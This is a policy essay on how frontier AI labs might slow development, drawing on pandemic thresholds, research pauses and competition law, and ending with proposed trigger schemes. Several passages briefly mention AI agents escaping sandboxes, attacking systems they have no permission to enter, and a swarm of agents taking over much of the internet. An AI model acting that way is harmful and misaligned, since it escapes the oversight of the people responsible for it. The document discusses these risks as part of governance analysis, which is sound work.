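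The modellers used intensive-care cases because hospitals were most likely to test the sickest patients. This made the count reliable but late, since people usually become seriously ill some time after infection. The gap between the two numbers also mattered, because if restrictions had both started and stopped at 100, small random changes in the count could have switched them on and off every few weeks.

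The next table gives results for different starting points. It assumes that each infected person would infect 2.4 others without any measures, that restrictions end when weekly cases fall to a quarter of the starting number, and that people with symptoms and their households stay at home throughout.

| Weekly ICU cases that start restrictions | Deaths over two years | Most ICU beds needed at once | Share of time under restrictions |
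|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 1,200 | 78% |
| 100 | 13,000 | 1,800 | 77% |
| 200 | 24,000 | 3,200 | 74% |
| 300 | 34,000 | 4,000 | 74% |
| 400 | 39,000 | 4,900 | 71% |

Starting at 60 cases instead of 400 prevents more than three-quarters of the deaths and adds only seven percentage points to the time under restrictions, or about seven weeks in two years. An early start adds so little time because restrictions have to come eventually in every row, and starting early mostly changes how many people are ill when they begin. The lower thresholds also leave more room for error. If each person infected 2.6 others instead of 2.4, starting at 400 would require 5,600 beds, more than the roughly 5,000 available, while starting at 60 would require 1,400.

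These results come from a simulation in which the government acts as soon as cases reach the threshold and people go on complying for two years. Ferguson and colleagues also left out economic and ethical consequences. Britain never adopted their rule, but Germany used a similar one from April to June 2021. Its "emergency brake" imposed night-time curfews and other restrictions on any district where weekly new cases stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row. The restrictions ended after five working days below 100. German cases peaked within days of the law taking effect, too soon for the law to be the main cause, so it is hard to tell how much it helped. But Germany showed that a government can write such a rule into law and apply it district by district.

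### Why a few days of delay can be expensive

When a problem doubles at regular intervals, each delay multiplies it. On 20 March 2020, SPI-M-O, a group of modellers advising the British government, estimated in its *Consensus view on Covid-19* that intensive-care cases were doubling every three to five days and warned that new measures would take two to three weeks to affect admissions. Even if the government acted at once, admissions could therefore grow by a factor of between about 7 (two weeks of doubling every five days) and 128 (three weeks of doubling every three days) before the measures had any effect.

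The right threshold follows from the same arithmetic:

threshold = highest tolerable level / 2^(delay / doubling time)

Suppose hospitals can admit 1,600 seriously ill patients a week, admissions double every four days, and measures take 16 days to work. Admissions will double four times after the government acts, so it must act by the time they reach 100 a week (1,600 / 2⁴). Hospitals would then be using about 6% of their capacity, and many people would think the measures premature. If the government waits four more days, admissions will peak at 3,200 a week, twice what hospitals can handle.

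Waiting also makes the restrictions last longer. Cases usually fall more slowly than they rise, and in Britain's first lockdown they took roughly 12 days to halve. At that rate, a four-day delay, which doubles cases, takes an extra 12 days of restrictions to undo. The UK's public inquiry into the pandemic concluded in 2025 that locking down one week earlier, on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March, would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. This figure also comes from a model.

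The formula works for any measure of AI that doubles at a steady rate. Suppose the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, and the labs need three months to agree on a slowdown and carry it out. Task length would grow by 68% in that time, so the trigger would have to be set at about 60% of the dangerous level. A week's delay would matter far less than it did in March 2020, which leaves time to check a doubtful result. However, pandemic restrictions reduce infections, whereas a slowdown doesn't make existing models less capable. Labs could not wait for capability to fall below a lower threshold before they resumed, so they would have to show that their safeguards had improved.

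### Short breaks planned in advance

A "circuit breaker" lockdown is a short, strict one with an end date fixed at the start. On 21 September 2020 the UK government's scientific advisers put it first on a list of measures to consider. They estimated that two weeks of tight restrictions could set the epidemic back by about four weeks. If cases fall as fast during the break as they rose before it, they fall for two weeks and take two more to return to their original level.

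The government chose milder measures, such as closing pubs at 10 p.m. and asking people to work from home. About one person in 500 in England had the virus at the time, and by late October about one in 100 did. England began a four-week lockdown on 5 November. In hindsight the delay looks like a mistake, though a two-week break in September would not have prevented the second wave unless something else had changed during the extra month.

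Wales tried a similar measure, a 17-day "firebreak" from 23 October to 9 November that overlapped with a school holiday. Cases fell, but most businesses then reopened. By December there were more cases than before the break, and Wales went back into lockdown on 20 December. The firebreak gained a few weeks, as such a break can, but contact tracing and the other measures in place afterwards were too weak to keep cases from rising.

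The epidemiologist Matt Keeling and colleagues modelled "precautionary breaks" that autumn. They suggested announcing a two-week break well in advance, so that families and businesses could prepare, and having it overlap with the school holiday to reduce disruption. In their model, too, the break reset the epidemic to an earlier level and gained time for other controls.

An early break is better than a late one of the same length. Suppose there are 100 new cases a week, and that weekly cases normally double every two weeks but halve during a two-week break. Without a break, they would reach 800 after six weeks. With a break at the start, they fall to 50, then rise to 100 and 200. With a break at the end, they rise to 200 and 400, then fall back to 200. Both plans finish with 200 cases a week, but far more people fall ill under the second.

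A planned break needs no trigger, so nobody has to prove that the danger has arrived. AI labs could schedule one too, for example by agreeing to stop large training runs for the same two weeks every year. They could prepare for it, and no lab could interpret it as an accusation. But a two-week break would gain only two weeks, since capabilities don't fall while labs wait. It would be worthwhile mainly if the labs used the time for work they couldn't do otherwise, such as testing each other's models.

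### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021, two US health agencies recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses. Six women had developed a rare kind of blood clot along with low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, and one of them had died. The recommendation was not binding, but vaccination sites across the country followed it almost immediately.

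Six cases in 6.8 million is less than one in a million. The agencies acted because the combination of symptoms was so unusual that chance was an unlikely explanation, and because the usual treatment for clots, heparin, could make this kind worse. During the pause they told doctors how to recognize and treat the condition, and searched for other cases. By 23 April they knew of 15 cases, including three deaths. An expert panel voted that day to resume vaccination, and the agencies ended the pause and added a warning about the risk to women under 50.

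Later cases confirmed that the alarm was correct, and the agencies used the pause well. The harm was also modest, because the Johnson & Johnson vaccine accounted for less than 5% of the doses given in the US and people could take either of two others. But in YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who considered the vaccine safe fell from 52% before the pause to 37% just after it, while trust in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines barely changed. Demand for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine never recovered.

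The polls can't show how much damage the pause did, because news of the clots might have frightened people even without it, and manufacturing problems and further safety warnings later reduced demand too. But they suggest that people can lose confidence in one product without losing it in the whole category. A lab whose model causes an alarm should expect to lose customers even if it fixes the problem within days, which gives labs another reason to resist a trigger. If regulators pause one model, its users can usually switch to an older or rival one, as patients switched vaccines.

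### Two pauses in virus research

In late 2011, news emerged that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch influenza much as people do, so critics feared that a similar virus could escape from a laboratory or that someone could copy the method. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced they would stop this kind of work for 60 days.

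The researchers' pause was voluntary and covered only experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They appear to have kept to it, probably because few laboratories could do the work and their leaders knew one another. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. In that time, governments and scientists debated the risks, both teams published their papers, and the US began writing rules for funding such research. In January 2013 the researchers ended the pause themselves, arguing that it had served its purpose, but they asked colleagues in countries that had not yet settled their rules, including the US, to keep waiting.

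The H5N1 case shows that rivals in a small field can pause their work together without a law, and that their agreement can hold past its original deadline. But the researchers who wanted to do the experiments also decided when to resume them. Frontier AI labs are similarly few, so a voluntary pause might be feasible, but they have much more money at stake than the virologists did.

The US government imposed a broader pause in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, including one that potentially exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. It stopped new federal funding for "gain-of-function" research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading between mammals through the air, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause didn't bind privately funded laboratories or those in other countries.

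The definition of which research to pause caused problems immediately. The pause halted 21 projects, and some of the scientists protested that their work was meant to develop vaccines or to give mice a form of MERS that researchers could study. The National Institutes of Health eventually exempted 10 of the 21. An AI slowdown that banned "dangerous capabilities research" would have the same problem, because testers sometimes have to bring out a dangerous ability to measure it.

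The pause had no deadline and was to last until the government adopted a new policy. Consultants wrote a study of about a thousand pages on the risks and benefits, and an advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016. Funding resumed only in December 2017, after 38 months, when the health department introduced a policy under which a panel of experts would review proposed experiments. The policy did not bring lasting agreement. Critics complained that the reviews were secret and covered too few projects, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause in funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

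The vaccine pause ended in ten days largely because regulators only had to find out how common the clots were and who was at risk. Ending the funding pause required deciding which experiments were worth their risks, and scientists still disagree about that. An AI slowdown meant to answer a narrow question, such as whether other labs' models also attack systems they have no permission to enter, could end within weeks. One that lasts until experts agree that advanced AI is safe could take years. Labs should know which kind of slowdown they are accepting before they sign.

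## Would competition law let rival labs slow down together?

The virologists who paused their bird flu experiments in 2012 took little legal risk because, unlike frontier labs, they weren't selling competing products. Competition law, or antitrust law in the US, exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less, and an agreement to release better models more slowly looks a lot like that. Four of the largest labs already face a lawsuit accusing them of making such an agreement.

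Any lab can legally slow down on its own, but agreeing with a competitor to do so risks breaking competition law. Many supporters of an industry-wide slowdown want that kind of agreement.

### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints.

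Some kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning in themselves. Rivals who fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output break the law simply by agreeing to do it, and a court won't hear evidence that the price was fair or the motive good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
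2. The defendants show that it also benefits competition, for example by making a new product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

No court has decided which test applies to a pact to delay a dangerous technology. Plaintiffs would call it a limit on output, since the labs' product is better models. The labs would answer that judges apply the per se rule only to kinds of agreements they know well from experience. That answer would be more convincing for a narrow pact, such as one to stop testing hacking agents until each lab has secured its sandboxes, than for a pact to halve the size of every training run.

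Even under the rule of reason, the labs would struggle at the second step because of a 1978 Supreme Court ruling, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's ethics code forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap, careless designs that endangered the public. The Court refused to weigh that danger. It held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", and that anyone seeking an exception for their industry should ask Congress.

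The usual argument for a slowdown is that unrestrained competition between labs could end in disaster. The engineers in the 1978 case made the same kind of argument, with lower stakes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust specialists for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One of them thinks the 1978 ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing other kinds of benefits against harm to competition. The expert adds that antitrust agencies have neither the remit nor the expertise to do so.

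The labs could argue that a shared minimum safety standard would help competition. Customers can't inspect a model for hidden dangers, so a standard might make them more willing to buy, including from unfamiliar companies. The Supreme Court left some room for this kind of argument in 1999, when it told a lower court to look more closely at a dental association's advertising rules, which might have protected patients from misleading claims. But the argument supports common safety tests better than a slowdown, because delaying a model's release doesn't show customers whether it is safe.

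Breaking section 1 can be a crime, though prosecutors mostly save criminal charges for price-fixing and similar schemes. Private lawsuits are the greater worry. Plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses, and a court can make any one defendant pay the whole sum. Suppose that 20 million subscribers each pay $240 a year and that a pact makes their subscriptions worth 5% less. Together they would lose $240 million a year, so the labs would owe $720 million for each year of the pact.

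### The carmakers who allegedly held back pollution controls

The closest precedent for a pact on the speed of technical progress is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and fitting pollution controls. According to the complaint, they had agreed not to install particular devices before set dates, and had told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year, although they could have done so a year earlier.

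The companies settled that autumn without admitting anything. They accepted a consent decree that barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential technical information about those controls. Because no judge ruled on the allegations, the case doesn't bind later courts. But it shows that the government has treated an agreement about the timing of technology as an antitrust offence, even without an agreement on prices.

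Defenders of a slowdown can fairly point out that the carmakers allegedly delayed safety equipment, whereas the labs would delay the product that needs it. After the 1978 ruling, this difference might not help the labs much in court. The carmakers' case also suggests how a well-meant pact could go wrong. If labs agreed on a timetable for introducing an expensive monitoring system, they could all use it as an excuse not to introduce the system sooner. Any common rule should therefore set a minimum level of safeguards and leave each lab free to do more.

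Officials can also use antitrust law against cooperation they dislike for other reasons. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to meet tighter emissions limits than the Trump administration wanted. The department closed the case the next year without taking action, after investigating the companies for months.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

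On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Their central claim, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, is that the companies made an agreement in public.

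*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the proposal and the approving replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis that day as the acceptance. They argue that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable, and that the coordination began to form in July, when senior employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They object to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing each company's own responsibility with a collective restraint, but not to a lab slowing down by itself or to labs asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

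The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* in 2007, a complaint has had to include facts that suggest one, and similar behaviour by rivals alone is not enough. "Dario is right" is hardly a promise to act, and Hassabis said the details needed work. OpenAI and Anthropic later slowed down for different lengths of time and gave different reasons, and Anthropic released a more capable model in November. The plaintiffs would also have to estimate how good their chatbots would have been without the alleged deal.

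Companies can form an illegal agreement without meeting or signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight in each letter, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices. The distributors went along with the main demands. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy among them, even without proof that they had discussed the plan with each other, because each joined knowing that it needed the others. An open essay calling on named rivals to slow down somewhat resembles those letters.

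A more recent case concerned US airlines, whose executives had often praised "capacity discipline", meaning restraint in adding seats. Passengers sued in 2015, claiming that these public remarks had helped four airlines coordinate. A judge let the case proceed, and two airlines settled for a total of $60 million without admitting wrongdoing. Companies that talk publicly about restraint can therefore face expensive lawsuits even if nobody proves a conspiracy.

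The labs' own arguments could also help the plaintiffs. One sign courts look for when deciding whether parallel conduct came from an agreement is that each company would have hurt itself by acting alone. Labs have repeatedly said that a lab hurts itself by slowing down alone, and the complaint quotes the July statement's reference to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If all the labs then slowed down in the same week, plaintiffs would argue that only an agreement could explain it, and the labs' statements would make it harder to claim that each had decided independently.

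None of the companies immediately responded to Huamani's request for comment. Before any trial, the plaintiffs must persuade a judge that their allegations would amount to a violation if true, and that they may sue on behalf of other subscribers. Antitrust class actions often take years. In the meantime, the suit probably gives the labs' lawyers a concrete reason to discourage their clients from discussing a slowdown with each other.

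### The request for an exemption

Amodei had foreseen this problem, and Huamani reports that in the essay he asked the government to mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a larger request that AI companies made to both Congress and federal regulators, for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

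Rival labs can probably discuss many safety issues legally already, but an agreement to slow down together would probably be illegal. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, can decide not to sue, but they can't stop subscribers or state governments from suing. The labs would therefore need a change to the Sherman Act, which only Congress can make.

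The official replies were hostile. The administration used the phrase "moat-digging"; in business slang, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

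Congress had been more receptive earlier in 2026, when senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies during work on the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

Ferguson worries that regulation would keep new companies out while the exemption let existing ones stop competing with each other. This is a good argument against the broad request. Suppose a safety rule costs every lab $200 million a year. A lab with $20 billion in revenue could easily afford that, but a start-up might never open, and the existing labs could then agree on how fast to improve their models. The argument is much weaker against an exemption that lets labs warn each other about a model's escape, particularly if new companies can join the exchange and the labs are barred from discussing prices or release dates.

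Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in their *Washington Monthly* article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They don't reject safety talks, though, and suggest how to structure them until the federal government offers better leadership.

The Chamber's experts were calmer but reached a similar conclusion. In November they were asked how antitrust law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow the rollout of new capabilities. Nearly all opposed a special exemption, and the most common answer was that official guidance would help. One mentioned a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another trusted agencies more than Congress because agencies can easily withdraw guidance once technology has made it outdated. A third would leave existing law alone and regulate frontier models in advance, arguing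 that the major developers have shown they lack the incentive to protect the public themselves.

Guidance seems the better remedy for labs that are afraid to share safety information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter useful cooperation even when the fear has little legal basis. Companies also have less official advice since the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024. But guidance can only explain the law, so if a pact to slow down is illegal, guidance would only confirm that.

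### The legal routes, from weakest protection to strongest

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies, and that the available routes differ in how much protection and oversight they provide. Most were designed for cooperation well short of a slowdown.

A lab that decides by itself to stop training needs no permission. It may respond to what its competitors do and announce its reasons, but it should be able to show that it had reasons of its own, such as a security weakness or the risk of being sued over an accident. Labs may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid companies from making joint requests to the government, even when they hope to gain from the result, so the July statement's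 request for government support probably does not violate the Act.

Rivals often write technical standards together, and one of the Chamber's experts thinks a standards organisation could deal with AI safety under existing law. A 2004 law requires courts to judge the work of such organisations under the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual losses for those that notify the government in advance. It protects the organisation but not the companies that take part. A 1984 law gives similar protection to joint research, but generally not to an agreement that restricts the members' other research, as a slowdown would.

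Standards bodies are also easy to capture. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring in some buildings. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel company that organised the recruitment was not immune from antitrust law. An AI standards body would therefore need members who don't work for the labs, and a fair way for newcomers to object. It could publish a test and recommend safeguards for models above a certain score, but telling its members to stop training would be much riskier legally.

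Companies can ask the Justice Department for a **business review letter**, which says whether it intends to sue over a plan they describe. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter covers only the facts the companies disclosed, and the department may change its mind later. The letter doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs, though it may make them less confident about suing. Two of the Chamber's experts recommend this route, and one asks for prompt replies. The department has promised these before: in 2020 it said it would answer within seven days when companies proposed joint work on COVID-19. A letter would suit a plan to share incident reports, but officials who warn about companies shutting out competitors are unlikely to write one for a slowdown.

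The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government invite competitors to make voluntary agreements to cooperate on a problem of national defence, and gives them a legal defence if someone sues. Many of the Act's powers have an expiry date, but the section on voluntary agreements does not. Officials were using that section in 2026. Michael Cadenazzi, a Pentagon official, said that such agreements let companies "communicate and work together, essentially collude" on supply problems, as quoted in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026). A federal notice that year offered the same protection to participants in the energy and defence industries, according to PRIA, a website that summarises federal rules.

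To set up an agreement, the President, or an official with delegated authority, must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defence or to preparations for it. Officials then consult the companies, with the antitrust agencies involved, and the sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must also find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the purpose. The agreement lasts up to five years unless the government renews it. It gives the companies a defence under federal and state antitrust law, but only for actions within its terms, and the companies must prove that they complied.

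This is the only existing route that could plausibly protect a joint slowdown. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which would be threatened by a swarm of agents that could take over much of the internet. However, governments have used these agreements mainly to produce or transport more goods, such as medical supplies in 2020, and opponents would say that slowing an industry is the opposite of the law's purpose. The route also depends on an administration that wants to use it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) describes how another part of the Act was used that October to increase oil refining.

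If a regulator with legal authority orders every lab to stop, the labs haven't agreed to anything, so section 1 of the Sherman Act hardly applies. Airlines didn't collude when a regulator's order made them all stop flying the 737 MAX on the same day. Stock exchanges coordinate their trading halts, but they do so under rules that the SEC approves. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that exchanges could fix their commissions, which would normally be illegal, because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates. State law can also protect companies if the state clearly sets the policy and actively supervises their conduct.

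Informal approval from officials does not protect companies from competition law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and gone along with their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court replied that only Congress could grant immunity. A White House accord that merely praised a slowdown would therefore give labs little protection.

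### The European Union

European law forbids the same kind of agreement in more explicit words. Article 101(1) of the EU's main treaty on how it works names agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". But Article 101(3) allows an agreement that meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
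- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable.
- It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

EU competition law gives more weight to benefits to society than US law does. In 2000 the European Commission approved an agreement among makers of more than 90% of Europe's washing machines to stop producing the least efficient models. The Commission estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. The agreement removed these machines because they harmed people other than their buyers, which is also the reason for delaying a dangerous AI model.

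The Commission can impose large fines when companies agree to hold technology back. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a liquid that cleans diesel exhaust. The three carmakers could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but they had effectively agreed not to compete to do so. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

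A short pause in one kind of training, with a clear condition for resuming, would be more likely to qualify for the exception in Article 101(3) than a general slowdown, because labs could more easily show that the restriction was indispensable. They might meet the last condition, that the agreement not let them eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products, if they kept competing on price and service. Companies must judge for themselves whether they qualify and be ready to prove it. The labs would also have to satisfy American law, so the European exception alone can't make a worldwide pact legally safe.

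### Three ways to build a trigger

Competition law affects who can adopt a slowdown trigger and what can hold a lab to it once the evidence meets it. For example, the trigger might be a score of 155 on an agreed test, and a lab's model might score 157.

| Design | Legal risk in the US | What makes a lab slow down |
|---|---|---|
| The labs sign a pact to stop at 155 | High | Trust, since a court would not enforce an illegal contract |
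| Each lab separately promises the public to stop if an independent evaluator finds that any model has reached 155 | Lower, if the promises are truly separate | Reputation, its own interest, and sometimes state law |
| The government orders all labs to stop at 155 | Very low for labs that obey | Legal penalties |

If the labs tried to solve the prisoner's dilemma between them with a private contract that penalized any lab for continuing development, the contract would give plaintiffs written proof of the agreement. It might also fail to bind the labs, because a lab that broke it could argue in its defense that the contract was illegal.

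Separate promises can work better than this suggests. A lab that expects to lose enough in a catastrophe will want to stop once it has reliable proof that its rivals have stopped. An independent evaluator could supply that proof by publishing what it saw at each lab, so the labs would not need to promise each other anything. A California law passed in 2025 could also give the promises some legal force. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A lab may revise its framework, and the penalty is small for a frontier lab, but the state imposes it rather than a competitor.

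To keep the promises separate, each lab would have to write its own policy, decide for itself whether to adopt the evaluator's threshold, and remain free to withdraw. If the labs jointly hired the evaluator and negotiated the threshold with it, plaintiffs could describe the evaluator as the go-between in a conspiracy, like the cinema chain in the 1939 case. A public body or a university could set the threshold instead.

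The wording of a lab's promise also matters, because "We will stop if our competitors do" is closer to an offer than a policy statement such as "We will stop if an evaluator finds this danger." In 2010 the FTC brought a case against the truck rental company U-Haul, partly because its chairman had used a public call with investors to signal that it would keep its prices up if its rival Budget did the same. The FTC didn't need to show that Budget had accepted, because a different law lets it act against an invitation to collude. A safety policy is easier to defend than a signal about prices, but a lab would still be wise to tie its promise to the evaluator's finding and say nothing about what it expects in return.

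A mandate avoids nearly all of these problems. It can include a penalty large enough to change the labs' incentives, and it can cover labs that would never have volunteered. But it needs a government willing to act, and in September the US government was calling the danger a hoax. Separate promises are therefore more realistic for the near future, though a mandate would be more dependable. Labs could prepare for both by publishing commitments that a legislature could later make compulsory.

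### Sharing test results

All of these designs require labs to share information with each other or with an evaluator. Competitors may legally share much of it. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the findings, and Felstead notes that members of the Frontier Model Forum have a voluntary information-sharing arrangement. Courts usually judge information exchanges under the rule of reason, asking whether they would help rivals coordinate prices, output or plans.

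On that basis, labs can fairly safely share:

- how an agent escaped from a sandbox, and how to prevent it
- test methods, scoring programs and known flaws in them
- results for models already on the market
- warnings about attacks by outsiders

The risk is much greater when labs share release dates, the timing and size of future training runs, prices, or detailed scores for unreleased models. A competitor can use a detailed score to judge how strong the next product will be and how urgently it needs to respond. If Anthropic learned that OpenAI's next model was only slightly better than the current one, Anthropic could safely take longer over its own, and its customers would wait longer for an improvement. The conversation after an exchange can be riskier than the exchange itself. Two labs that compare sandbox failures are doing safety work, but they have started to coordinate output if one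 then asks when the other plans to resume training.

A trigger needs some of the information that is legally risky for labs to share. Until 2023, the antitrust agencies' health care guidelines, which other industries also relied on, treated certain surveys as safe. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five companies, with none accounting for more than 25% of it. Frontier labs would probably have failed the last test because they are few and differ greatly in size. The three-month delay would also have made the data too old for a trigger, since the leading lab may be only three months ahead.

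The better solution is for an independent evaluator, perhaps one embedded in the labs, to collect current scores in confidence and announce only whether a model has crossed the threshold. Competitors would then learn that someone has a model above 155, but not whether it scored 156 or 190. If only two labs are near the threshold, though, a lab that knows its own model scored 150 can still work out that the other lab's model crossed. The evaluator could reduce this problem by using a few widely spaced thresholds and by telling the public and the labs at the same time, so that no lab gets private news about a rival. The announcement should omit the labs' future plans, and each lab should decide on its response without consulting the others, unless the law already prescribes one.

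## Which trigger schemes have been proposed, and should a slowdown wait for a trigger at all?

An announced test score could trigger a slowdown of frontier AI development, but lab leaders and outside researchers published several alternatives in the second half of 2026. Under some of these, the slowdown would start on a fixed date, even without a bad result, because their supporters think there is already enough evidence to act.

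Leicht (2026), who writes about the politics of AI, divides the proposals into three types in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. A safety gate is a standard a lab must meet before it goes further. An input limit reduces the resources for AI development, such as computing power. A speed limit allows only so much progress at a time. Leicht would combine all three in sequence.

On this view, slowing the frontier is different from regulating safety. Someone could oppose strict safety rules and still want slower progress, to give companies time to defend their systems and legislators time to pass a bill before the next generation of models arrives. Leicht also expects that the speed of progress will eventually frighten politicians. If nobody has prepared a better method by then, politicians may shut down a lab or two.

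### Safety gates

At a safety gate, a lab usually has to present a safety case, which is a documented argument, open to outside review, that a model is acceptably safe in a given use. For example, a lab might argue that a model can't escape its sandbox, and support this with the results of attempted escapes, a description of its monitoring, and an explanation of what would happen if the monitoring failed. Reviewers look for gaps in the argument, and the lab has to stop until it has closed any serious ones.

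Amodei included a gate in the legislation he outlined on 30 November, which rests on five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A lab assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee check whether the lab's precautions work as described.
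4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A lab waits, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government blocks models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", in words quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

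The assessments, tests and evaluators would supply the evidence for the gate. An agency would still have to decide which protections each capability requires. For example, if a model can break into well-protected systems, the agency might require security good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model's weights.

In September, Amodei suggested either limiting computing power or blocking models that lacked matching safeguards. According to Parekh (2026), in the investor newsletter *AI*, Amodei now prefers blocking because it rewards labs for making models safer and doesn't just slow them down. Parekh thinks the plan comes close to requiring a licence to train, since the government could stop a training run even without an imminent danger.

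The limits OpenAI proposed the same day combine a speed limit with a gate, because labs would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before each increase in the ceiling on AI's abilities. Parekh notes that the proposal, which suggests perplexity as a measure of progress, has no waiting period, no role for government and no enforcement. Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, considers OpenAI's two principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a rising ceiling can still restrain labs, though it may not restrain them much if they decide for themselves when it rises.

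The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping risk instead of capability. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a law limiting each company to less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. That is still a very high risk, since 1% every month adds up to about 11% in a year. A lab could meet the limit however it chose, such as by using safer algorithms that need ten times as much computing power. The group considers this the best system in principle, but warns that risk estimates are subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them.

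### Input limits

The risk ceiling is the last of four options that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The group would start with the simplest, a temporary pause on improving frontier models. A government could enforce it by requiring labs to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. The group thinks the US could order this with almost no preparation, and sees it as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

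Its second option would let some research resume. Labs might have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Each lab would publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%, so any attempt to develop better models there would also help its competitors. Auditors would then not have to judge whether a project was really about safety.

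In November, two members of the group proposed a simpler rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). It would cap the share of computing power spent on capabilities research, for instance at 15% from January 2027. The lab in their example spends 64% on such research and 19% on serving customers. To comply, it would have to cut its capabilities research by more than three-quarters, but it could earn money from the computing power this freed.

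The cap would become looser as labs bought more chips. If a lab's total computing power doubled every year, 15% of the total would equal its original research budget after about two years. A government could avoid this by lowering the percentage each year or by setting the limit as a fixed amount of computing power. Westover, who also writes for the AI Futures Project, suggests a limit of either 10% of the computing power labs are using at the end of 2026 or zero.

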